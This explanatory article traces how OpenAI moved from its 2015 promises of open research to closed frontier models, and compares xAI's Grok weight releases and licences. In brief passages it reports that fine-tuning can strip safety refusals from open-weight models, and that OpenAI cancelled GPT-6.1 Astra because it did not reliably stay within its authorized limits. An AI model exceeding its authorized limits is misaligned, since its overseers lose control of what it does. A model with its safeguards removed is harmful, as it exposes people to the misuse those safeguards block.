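# OpenAI, Altman, Musk and the meaning of "open" in AI labs

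## What OpenAI promised in 2015 and what can be opened in an AI model

OpenAI is the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. The word "open" in its name referred to its plan to share its research with the world. Today it keeps its strongest models on its own servers and sells access to them. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the lab added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025 the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit became a public benefit corporation, a company that must advance a stated mission alongside its commercial aims.

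Musk left the board in February 2018, started his own AI company in 2023 and sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024. He lost, but the argument over the word "open" continued. It depends on what the founders wrote in 2015 and on which parts of an AI model can be opened.

### The founders and Google

In 2015 Altman was president of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in very young startups. Musk ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and Sutskever was a machine-learning researcher at Google. Altman and Musk became co-chairs of OpenAI, Sutskever became its research director, and Brockman became its chief technology officer.

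The first approach on record is an email Altman sent Musk on May 25, 2015. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects it along with many others that came out through the later lawsuit. Altman thought that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong "to the world via some sort of nonprofit".

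They were aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as smart as humans. According to Fortune (2025), the worry at the time was that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, would reach AGI first. Open-sourcing was the remedy, since no single company could control a technology that everybody had. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and attributed to it a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He was describing a competitor, and he offered no evidence for this in the email. He was milder in public. In an interview quoted in The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company*, he said the best defence against misuse of AI is to "empower as many people as possible to have AI".

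On the day OpenAI launched, Fortune (2015) reported that AI researchers with commercial ties often shared their work in papers, though commercial interests ultimately guided that work. Publishing papers would therefore not have set OpenAI apart. Its founders offered a lab without shareholders and some broader kind of sharing, which they described differently in different places.

### The public commitments

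The best-known text is the launch post of December 11, 2015, in which OpenAI (2015) announced that it would work for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". AI, the founders wrote, should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The concrete commitments fill two sentences:

- Researchers "will be strongly encouraged to publish their work", in the form of papers, blog posts or code.
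- The lab's patents "(if any) will be shared with the world".
- The lab would "freely collaborate with others across many institutions", and it expected to join companies in developing new technologies and putting them to use.

The patent line is the only firm promise about something the lab would own, and "(if any)" means there might be no patents to share. The lab said it would encourage researchers to publish, but it did not require them to or promise to publish everything itself. It also set no terms for collaboration. Still, readers saw the promises as generous. Three days later, Lashinsky (2015), in *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines*, summed up the plan as research for non-commercial uses "that can be widely shared".

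In the emails about the post, Brockman wanted wording that would appeal to the researchers he hoped to hire, and Musk wrote on December 8 that "[t]he whole point of this release is to attract top talent." Musk also asked for a headline figure of $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside the spending of Google or Facebook. The post said that $1 billion had been committed. In a later court brief, OpenAI (2025) put the charitable contributions it received between 2016 and 2020 at about $133.2 million. The post may still have been sincere, but it was worded to recruit and impress. A blog post has little legal force of its own, though a court may treat it as evidence of what donors expected.

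Altman went further in a 2015 interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. He expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence and said it would be "open source and useable by everyone" instead of just Google. "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone," he added. This is the broadest promise of openness among these early statements, and he made it without qualifiers such as "encouraged" or "if any".

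The legal text is narrower. OpenAI's lawyers filed its certificate of incorporation, which legally created the corporation, in Delaware on December 8, 2015. A copy is attached to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) that OpenAI sent to California's attorney general. Article Three defines the corporation's "specific purpose" as funding the "research, development and distribution of technology related to" AI. It adds that "the corporation will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable."

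In that sentence, "will seek to" commits the lab only to an effort, and "when applicable" makes the effort conditional. The certificate has no test for when the condition holds and doesn't name anyone to decide. It also doesn't define "open source" or list what the technology includes. The nearby rules about money, by contrast, are absolute. The corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person", its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to the purposes in Article Three, and no part of its income or assets "shall ever inure to the benefit of any director". The open-source sentence could be read either as one of those purposes or only as a description of how the lab would pursue them.

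Popular accounts tend to omit the qualifiers. For example, the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* describes the founding commitment as a promise to develop the technology openly, so that others could freely use the models, code and research. Altman's interview supports that reading better than the certificate does. OpenAI also amended the certificate in April 2020, and the corporation now "will seek to distribute" its technology for the public benefit "when applicable". A company can distribute a product by selling it, which is hard to reconcile with open-sourcing it.

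Musk's lawsuit treated openness and nonprofit status as separate conditions. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, in a ruling that sent the case to trial, said Musk claimed to have attached two terms to his contributions: that OpenAI "be open source" and that it remain a nonprofit. The lab could have broken either term while honouring the other, since a charity can keep its discoveries secret and a for-profit company can give its models away.

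The founders had talked about withholding technology before they launched. In June 2015 Altman proposed to Musk an "ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't", and Musk replied, "Agree on all". In November Altman said the bylaws would require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might endanger humanity. The bylaws that took effect on January 4, 2016 deal with elections, committees, grants and indemnities, but they don't contain that requirement or any other rule on releasing or withholding technology.

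An early version of OpenAI's "About" page, written when the lab had 60 full-time researchers and engineers, came closer to a stated policy. The lab published at conferences and open-sourced "software tools for accelerating AI research". The sentence that matters most for later disputes is "We will not keep information private for private benefit". The lab also expected, in the long term, to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns".

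This is the only early text that separates good reasons for secrecy from bad ones. It allows secrecy for safety but not for private advantage. The rule is clear but hard to apply from outside, because a lab that withholds a model for fear of misuse also keeps it from competitors, and an observer can't easily tell which motive is behind the decision. The promised "formal processes" might have helped by leaving a record of the reasons.

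### What there is to open

For ordinary software, the basic meaning of "open source" is settled. The public gets the human-readable code and permission to use, change and share it. The term is harder to apply to an AI model, because most of what makes a model useful is not code that anyone wrote.

An AI model is a very long calculation. The computer takes in text or an image as numbers, then multiplies and adds them in a fixed pattern that programmers design, to produce an answer. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and the computer finds them by training. It starts with random weights, has the model predict something, such as the next word of a text, measures the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. After enough of these steps, the weights contain what the model has learned. They can be saved as files, and anyone with those files, the code for the pattern and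 enough computing power can run the model.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. It starts from the model's existing weights instead of random ones and uses far fewer examples, so it costs a fraction of the original training. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical notes. Fine-tuning can remove behaviors as well as add them. When a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, the refusals depend on the weights, so more training can undo them. *Beyond the Binary*, a policy report on open-weight models by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), notes that this takes little money or effort, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken a model's safeguards by accident.

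A developer can also let people use a model without giving them its weights. An API (application programming interface) is a paid connection through which outside software sends requests to a model on the developer's servers and gets answers back. The developer can monitor and filter the traffic, turn customers away, raise the price, or replace the model at any time. Some developers also sell fine-tuning this way, training the model on the customer's examples under terms the developer sets. A closed model is one that outsiders can reach only through an API or the developer's app. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whatever else the developer withholds.

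| Component | What an outsider can do with it | What is out of reach without it |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Learn the method, criticise it, build on the ideas | Knowing how the developer got its results, other than by guesswork |
| Training code | Inspect the exact procedure and rerun it on other data | Repeating the training faithfully, since papers omit many settings |
| Training data | Search it for private, copyrighted or biased material; trace behaviour to its source | Rebuilding the same model from scratch; checking what went into it |
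| Weights | Run the model privately, study its internals, fine-tune and copy it | Using the model independently of the developer |
| Evaluation results | See what the developer tested for and how the model did | Judging the developer's claims without running new tests |
| Licence | Know which uses, changes and copies are lawful | Building on the released files with legal confidence |
| API access | Use the model without owning the hardware; probe its answers | Building a closed model into other software |

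Developers can release almost any combination of these. Özcan and colleagues point out that many releases described as open provide only the weights, without the data or the full code. They prefer the term "open-weight" for such releases because users can adapt the model but cannot reproduce it. How much a developer must release to call a model "open source AI" is still in dispute.

Unlike the other items, the licence grants permission but conveys no technical ability. Some open-source licences let people keep their modifications to themselves, while others require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Altman had the first kind in mind in 2015, when he told Levy that people who repurposed OpenAI's work would not have to share the result. A licence can also forbid certain uses, but such bans are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations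 that users in China put open-weight models from Meta, the owner of Facebook, to military uses that the licence prohibited. A developer can quickly shut down an API but cannot take back weights that others have copied.

The launch post covers little of this list. It mentions papers, code and patents, but not weights, training data, evaluation results or an API. The founders may not have left these out deliberately. They were describing a research lab with no product, and for many research models of that period, a capable group could use the paper and code to train its own copy. Fewer groups can do this as training grows more expensive. Those who cannot afford the computing power can still learn how a model works from the paper and code, but they need the weights to get a working copy.

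### Research, technology and benefits

The founders' statements mix three promises that a lab can keep or break separately. Open research means publishing what the lab learns. Open technology means releasing the technology itself, so that others can run and change it without asking. Widely shared benefits means that people in general end up better off, however that happens. A lab could publish all its methods but keep its weights private, or release its weights while saying little about how it trained them. It could also keep both private, sell access to the model, and argue that cheap medical advice or new medicines spread the benefits more widely than releasing the weights would.

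Brockman made part of this distinction in March 2016, when a fact checker for *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. In a draft answer included in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, he wrote that giving research away seemed best in the short term, but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". In either case, the lab would be "giving away all the benefits of all of our research". Musk replied, "Sounds good". Sutskever had made a similar distinction in a private email that January.

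The promises also differ in how easily anyone can check them. Anyone can see whether a lab has published a paper or a model's weights. No comparable test exists for whether benefits have reached humanity, or how evenly, so a lab can still claim to be keeping that promise long after it has stopped publishing.

In its tax filings, OpenAI kept its promise to benefit humanity but dropped its promise to share its plans and capabilities openly. American charities must describe their mission to the tax authority every year, and the authority can use the description to judge whether they still deserve their tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares OpenAI's descriptions. In 2016 the lab wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" and wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". The line about open sharing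 disappeared in 2018. By the filing for 2024, the statement had shrunk to one sentence, which said that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

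## How OpenAI moved from open research to closed frontier models

OpenAI dropped the line on open sharing from its tax filings in 2018 but kept publishing papers, code and some model weights. It closed its strongest models in steps between 2019 and 2023. It first cited fear of misuse, and later also cited revenue and competition. In 2025 it released the weights of two new language models, but its frontier models (those at or near the highest capability reached so far) remain closed.

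### Early tools and the 2018 Charter

OpenAI had no product in its first years and gave away much of what it built. In 2016 it released Gym, a free collection of simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole or playing Atari games, for training and comparing programs that learn by trial and error. In June 2018 it published a paper on a language model called GPT, along with code and weights, so outsiders could read how the model was made, run it and alter it.

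By then OpenAI had already announced that it would publish less. In its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, OpenAI committed itself to providing "public goods", which at the time included most of its AI research. But it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

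Safety and security are the only reasons in that sentence. Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI wrote that it would need "substantial resources" and that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AI's effects on society. A lab that must raise money and stay ahead of others has reasons for secrecy unrelated to safety. OpenAI did not acknowledge those reasons in the Charter, but it was citing one of them within about two years.

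### GPT-2's staged release

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write a page or more of coherent English. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It produced a reasonable sample about half the time on familiar topics but could do badly on technical ones.

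OpenAI published a technical paper, a much smaller version of GPT-2 and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages.

OpenAI called its decision to withhold GPT-2 an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It knew other researchers could rebuild the model, but hoped to limit how many groups did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish. The digital-rights group EFF took no side on whether the model should have been withheld, but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them.

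In May 2019 OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release, publishing a model in steps, with smaller or more restricted versions first. MIT Technology Review noted that the smallest version was 8% the size of the full model.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version the public could download | What else OpenAI shared |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper, code for generating text |
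| May | 355 million | Samples of GPT-2's writing, part of the training text; larger versions for selected partners |
| August | 774 million | Early results from partners, a model legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Code, a program for detecting GPT-2's writing, notes on the model's biases |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

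Between release stages, OpenAI and four universities and research centres studied how people might misuse the model. Their results gave some support to the original worry. In August OpenAI reported a Cornell study in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked some of the samples, so the study measured what a propagandist could do with GPT-2's help rather than what the model could do unaided. OpenAI said results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models.

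Detecting machine-written text was also hard. OpenAI thought a usable detector would have to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time, but existing methods reached only the low to mid 90s in its own research. Even a filter that misjudged only 5% of human writing would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million genuine posts.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model anyway on November 5 (Synced, 2019). In support of the decision, it reported that readers had scored the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist or anarchist propaganda, but OpenAI said it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far".

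This doesn't settle whether the original fear was justified, because OpenAI had looked for misuse while the public had only the smaller versions. It also conceded that it could not know of every threat. The staged release may have prevented some harm, or there may have been little harm to prevent.

Withholding GPT-2 had also become less useful. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. By November other developers had released larger language models. OpenAI said it finished the staged release partly to give the field a complete test case for this kind of release.

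### GPT-3 and the paid API

OpenAI published a research paper on GPT-3 in 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Unlike with GPT-2, OpenAI did not release the weights. On June 11 of that year it launched its first commercial product, an API through which approved customers could use GPT-3. It had set up its for-profit subsidiary in 2019.

In the announcement, OpenAI (2020) answered the obvious question of why it had not open-sourced the model. It gave three reasons:

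- Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work.
- Large models were so expensive to run that only bigger companies could have used the weights, whereas smaller businesses could afford an API.
- OpenAI could cut off customers who misused an API, but it could not take back an open model that turned out to be harmful.

Running costs are a good reason to offer an API, but OpenAI could have offered one and published the weights too. A small firm that could never run GPT-3 itself would have lost nothing if a university had downloaded it. Protecting revenue is a stronger reason to withhold the weights, because a large cloud company could have used them to sell the same service at a lower price.

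OpenAI still cited the risk of misuse, as it had with GPT-2, and acted on it. It reviewed each application before it launched, asking who would use it and how freely they could generate text, and said it would end access for harassment, spam or deliberate deception. But money now came first among the reasons OpenAI listed. On the day the API launched, The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) contrasted OpenAI's earlier decision to withhold a text generator for fear of misuse with its decision to sell one.

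On September 22, 2020, Microsoft announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3. In its announcement, OpenAI (2020) left out the word "exclusively" and stressed that existing and future API customers would still have access. The risk of misuse could justify sharing GPT-3 with only one trusted partner, but it's harder to see why safety would require an exclusive licence, which rules out other partners however careful they are. Exclusivity is a commercial term that made GPT-3 more valuable to Microsoft.

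Even so, GPT-3 was only partly closed. OpenAI did not release the weights, but it published a paper that gave the model's size and described how it was trained.

### GPT-4 and "we were wrong"

When OpenAI announced GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, it ended its practice of publishing the details of how it built its models. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described GPT-4 as a Transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on public and licensed data and then refined with human feedback. Citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", OpenAI gave no further details about the model's size and design, hardware, computing power, dataset or training method.

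OpenAI had published much of the research behind GPT-3 while withholding the technology, but with GPT-4 it withheld most of the research too. It did release test results, Evals (open-source software for testing models) and a system card describing the model's risks and what OpenAI had done about them.

One piece of research in the GPT-4 technical report shows how far OpenAI's secrecy went. The company wanted to show that it could forecast a big model's performance from small ones. It trained smaller models in a similar way, with up to 10,000 times less computing power, and fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to their results. C is the computing power used in training, L is the model's final prediction error, and a, b and c are constants. The constant c is the error that would remain however much computing power the developer added.

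OpenAI reported that the curve predicted GPT-4's error with high accuracy. Its published chart shows computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's total, with GPT-4 at 1, so readers can see that the forecast worked but cannot tell how much computing power GPT-4 used.

In the report, OpenAI gave competition and safety equal weight as reasons for its secrecy. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, put competition first in two interviews published the next day. He told Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, that OpenAI was withholding details primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment". He said the company did not want rivals to copy GPT-4 quickly, and that safety would become a reason later, as models grew more capable.

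Sutskever repeated the ranking to a reporter for The Verge, saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*). Asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, he replied, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that if AGI was going to be extremely powerful, it made no sense to open-source it, and that within a few years this would be obvious to everyone.

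Sutskever gave competition as his main reason for hiding how OpenAI had built GPT-4, a model already on sale. When he said "we were wrong," he meant the founders' policy, which he thought was a mistake because of the danger of future AI. He did not say that OpenAI closed GPT-4 because it was dangerous. His change of mind may have been less sudden than it sounded, since in a private email in January 2016 he had already distinguished between sharing AI's benefits and sharing the research.

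Vincent also asked Sutskever about the suspicion that OpenAI hid its training data to avoid copyright lawsuits. Sutskever answered that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI kept it private for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data. Legal risk therefore remains a possible motive, though OpenAI didn't state it.

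The secrecy made it harder for outsiders to judge the model. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI told Vincent that people can't predict where a model will fail unless they know what it was trained on. He compared using a model without that knowledge to trusting a self-driving car that had never trained in snow. Sutskever agreed that everyone would learn more about a model if more people studied it, and said OpenAI gave some academic institutions access for this purpose.

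Besides hiding its methods from rivals, a company that keeps its product closed can gain commercially from user feedback. OpenAI's Ryan Lowe told Kahn that the company had used feedback from ChatGPT users to refine GPT-4. More users meant more feedback, which helped improve the model and attract more users. Someone who downloads a model and runs it privately sends nothing back to the developer unless they choose to.

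### Smaller open releases and a change of tone

During this period OpenAI kept releasing some models outside its main GPT line. CLIP (2021) matches images with descriptions, and Whisper (2022) transcribes speech. OpenAI published the weights of both, but not their training data. It also open-sourced Triton, a programming language for the chips that run AI models.

OpenAI (2024) cited all three in a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that was collecting views on open-weight models. OpenAI praised open weights for letting academics study models' internals and letting people run models on their own devices. But it argued that its flagship models had to stay behind APIs and apps so that it could deal with problems it discovered after release. For example, OpenAI and Microsoft had found state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 and disrupted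 their operations. OpenAI said it couldn't have done this if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware.

In its 2024 comment, OpenAI repeated the revenue and misuse reasons it had given for closing GPT-3. It did not give competition as a reason for keeping models closed, although Sutskever had called it the main reason for GPT-4's secrecy a year earlier. OpenAI also wrote that even its most capable models at the time were "not rated as especially risky", so its safety case rested on being able to respond to misuse, not on tests showing that GPT-4 was too dangerous to release.

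Competition then pushed OpenAI back toward openness. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit, Altman admitted that DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead and said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open-sourcing its technology, as Fortune (2025) reported. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that a new open-source strategy was not its highest priority.

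It was an odd admission less than two years after Sutskever, who had since left the company, predicted that open-sourcing would soon look plainly unwise. Naveen Rao, a vice-president at the data company Databricks, gave Fortune a business explanation. He said that value was moving from the models themselves to the systems companies build around them, and that an open-weight model would give OpenAI a foothold with customers who did not want to use ChatGPT or its API. In *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, published by the newsletter Stratechery in 2025, Altman was asked whether closing its models had been unnecessary, and perhaps even bad for OpenAI's business. He hinted that open models were coming.

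OpenAI released two models in August 2025 under the name gpt-oss. According to The Vanguard's *OpenAI GPT OSS Open Model Release Marks Major Shift*, the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, has about 120 billion parameters and runs on a single high-end chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, needs only 16 gigabytes, which some home computers have. Both are released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the models without paying OpenAI.

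OpenAI kept the training data and code private and held back its best models. The Vanguard compares the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini and the smaller with o3-mini, which were lighter, cheaper models in OpenAI's range. A company can afford to give away a model at that level if customers will still pay for a better one.

The gpt-oss models are OpenAI's first open-weight general-purpose language models since GPT-2. The Vanguard overstates the gap when it describes them as OpenAI's return to open weights "after more than six years". OpenAI released GPT-2's full weights in November 2019, less than six years earlier, and Whisper's in 2022.

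In October 2025, OpenAI released a smaller follow-up, gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models fine-tuned from gpt-oss to check content against a written policy. There is little sign of open releases in the second half of 2026. The nine latest entries on OpenAI's release page, from July 9 to November 4, include no open-weight model, nor do the nine latest items in its *Product News and Updates*, from October 21 to November 10. Neither list covers the first half of the year.

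### Frontier models in 2026

By 2026 OpenAI kept the weights of its frontier models private by default. Its announcements dealt with who could use which version and under what safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that are supposed to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks.

Sometimes the pressure to restrict access came from the government. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request. Officials feared that people could misuse such models, for example in cyberattacks, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI set to launch most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026). OpenAI objected that the restriction kept the best tools away from developers and companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government*. OpenAI wanted to sell access to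 more people, not to publish the weights. It launched the model publicly on July 9, after further government tests.

With its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI itself argued for stronger restrictions. The company rates the danger of its models under internal rules called the Preparedness Framework, in which "Critical" is the top level. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, that Astra was its first model to reach that level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

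OpenAI began rolling out Astra that month as a closed model, and in October it brought GPT-6 to ChatGPT users worldwide. On November 17 it launched GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Both are closed and meet the Critical threshold, according to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*. OpenAI tightened the safeguards for riskier cybersecurity requests, which also blocks some legitimate research into security flaws. It had called off the intermediate model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests.

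OpenAI offers more of these abilities to customers it has vetted. On November 5, 2026, it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA reports that OpenAI gave it first to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its access tier for authorized security work such as testing a client's defences by attacking them. The company planned to extend access within weeks to all approved Daybreak Red customers, but not to the general public.

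The GPT-6 Cyber release resembles GPT-2's staged release in 2019, with trusted partners getting access first and others later. But OpenAI expected to publish GPT-2's full weights at the end if nothing went wrong, and it did publish them. The last planned stage for GPT-6 Cyber is access for a larger group of approved customers.

The evidence of danger is also much stronger than in 2019, when OpenAI was guessing how people might misuse GPT-2. According to CNA, OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber had helped its researchers find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and develop working attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. These figures come from OpenAI, which benefits when its product looks powerful. But the Firefox result has outside support, since Mozilla, which makes the browser, classed all 81 flaws as high severity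 and has begun releasing fixes.

### What OpenAI still publishes

OpenAI still publishes, but it now shares much more about what its models do than about how it makes them. It continues to issue system cards. In August 2026 it released a technical report on how a group of its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test that July. In October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check.

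Mathematicians can verify those proofs without access to the model, but they need OpenAI to tell them how many failed attempts there were for each success and whether similar proofs were in the training data. Outsiders face a similar limit with system cards and incident reports, because the company chooses what to disclose and holds most of the evidence.

OpenAI also offers access as a partial substitute for openness. In July 2026 it announced free use of ChatGPT's most advanced models for 100,000 academic researchers, but the offer does not include the models' weights.

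OpenAI predicted in its 2018 Charter that safety concerns would lead it to publish less of its ordinary research and more about safety. It did both, but safety was not the only reason it published less, and according to Sutskever it was not the main reason in the case of GPT-4.

### How the stated reasons changed

OpenAI has added reasons for being less open over time. It cited misuse for GPT-2, misuse, revenue and running costs for GPT-3, and competition for GPT-4. In 2026 it again emphasized misuse, this time citing test results, but the commercial reasons remain. Distillation, which means training another model on a model's outputs to copy some of its abilities, is both a security and a business concern. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, it said that more groups were trying to distill its models.

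GPT-3 offers a rough check on the misuse argument. In 2025 OpenAI let anyone download gpt-oss, which is far more capable than the GPT-3 of 2020, but it appears never to have released GPT-3's weights. The danger OpenAI described in 2020 is therefore unlikely to be what keeps them private today. The reason may be more mundane, such as a lack of demand for an obsolete model or legal worries about its training data.

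| Release | Weights | Research and data | Reason given at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Smallest version only | Paper; no training code or dataset | Misuse |
| GPT-2, November 2019 | Public | Paper, code, part of the dataset | For release: no strong evidence of misuse |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Private | Paper, including the model's size | Revenue, running costs, misuse |
| CLIP, 2021, and Whisper, 2022 | Public | Papers and code; no dataset | For release (stated in 2024): research and local use |
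| GPT-4, 2023 | Private | Test results and system card; no size, dataset or method | Competition, safety |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | Public | Model size; no training data or code | For release: Altman's "wrong side of history" |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2, 2026 | Private | Test results and safety findings | For safeguards: misuse in cyberattacks |
| GPT-6 Cyber, 2026 | Private; vetted customers only | Findings on Firefox and Linux flaws | For limited access: misuse in cyberattacks |

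## What Musk's own AI company has opened and kept closed

Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok, also keeps its strongest models closed. He founded it in 2023 as xAI. According to CNA, SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and in May Musk said xAI would stop being a separate company and become SpaceXAI.

The company has released the weights of two Grok models, one in 2024 and one in 2025. Musk has promised to release more, including a third model, the code of his social network X, and possibly later versions of Grok.

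### Grok-1

On March 17, 2024, a few weeks after Musk sued OpenAI, xAI published the weights of Grok-1, giving him an open model of his own to cite. Analytics India Magazine's *Elon Musk's xAI Open Sources Grok* pointed out that he was suing OpenAI for not open-sourcing its models.

xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) gives the model's size as 314 billion parameters, nearly twice that of GPT-3. Grok-1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that parts of the network are split into "experts", in this case eight. The model uses two of them, or about a quarter of its weights, for each token (a word or piece of a word). This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need a different pair. Willison (2024), a programmer, estimated in *Grok-1 code and model weights release* that running the model would take 320 gigabytes of memory on graphics chips, far more than a home computer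 has.

The licence was Apache 2.0, the permissive one that OpenAI later chose for gpt-oss. But xAI released only the base model, so anyone who wanted a chatbot had to fine-tune it for conversation themselves. The company kept its training data private and described it only as "a large amount of text data".

### Grok 2.5 and its licence

xAI next released weights 17 months later, and in the meantime Musk kept criticising OpenAI for being closed. In February 2025 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI should "return to the open source, safety-focused force for good it once was". Futurism accused him of a double standard, since xAI had launched Grok 3 that week and had kept every model after Grok-1 closed. In May, at the Qatar Economic Forum, he attacked OpenAI for becoming a "for-profit company that is closed source", according to Tech Newsday's *xAI Issues Open-Source Grok 2.5* (2025).

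On August 23, 2025, Musk announced that Grok 2.5, which he called "our best model last year", was now open source. Dataconomy's *xAI open sources Grok 2.5 model on Hugging Face* (2025) reproduces his post. xAI labels the weights Grok 2. OpenAI had released gpt-oss earlier that month, and Tech Newsday thought Musk was probably responding to that release.

This time xAI released a finished chat model, closer to what its customers had been using. But the European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* reports that xAI released no training code, base-model weights or information about the data.

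The licence is also much stricter than Grok-1's. The version that xAI (2025) revised on November 4 has these main terms:

- Research and non-commercial use are free. Businesses may use the model only if they and their affiliates follow xAI's acceptable use policy.
- Users may fine-tune Grok 2, but they may not use the model or its outputs to train or improve any other general-purpose AI model.
- Anyone who distributes Grok 2, or a product that includes it, must prominently display "Powered by xAI".
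- The licence is revocable. It ends at once if a user breaches it, and the user must then delete every copy.

The text also contradicts itself. One clause bans training other models on Grok 2's outputs, but under another, the agreement places no restrictions on how people use those outputs. Lawyers would probably advise a company to obey the stricter clause.

The November text is a revision, but it did not introduce the limits. In August, The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reported the conditions on commercial use and the ban on training other large models, and Tech Newsday described the licence as revocable. Dataconomy reported that the AI engineer Tim Kellogg called it "custom with some anti-competitive terms".

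A revocable licence is a serious problem for a business. If a company builds a product on Grok 2, xAI could later withdraw the company's rights to the model, and the company would legally have to stop using it. Grok-1 doesn't carry this risk because its Apache licence is irrevocable for anyone who keeps to its terms.

Grok 2 is an open-weight model, but Musk was wrong to call it open source, because its licence restricts what people may do with it. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences, classifies it as "Proprietary Free". OpenAI released gpt-oss under looser terms.

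| | Grok-1 | Grok 2 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of weights | March 2024 | August 2025 | August 2025 |
| Parameters | 314 billion | 269.5 billion | About 120 billion |
| Hardware needed | About 320 GB of graphics memory | Eight chips with more than 40 GB each | One chip with 80 GB |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | xAI's own, revocable | Apache 2.0 |
| Place in the developer's range | Base version of its first Grok model | Its best model of the previous year | Close to its lighter, cheaper models |
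| Training data | Private | Private | Private |

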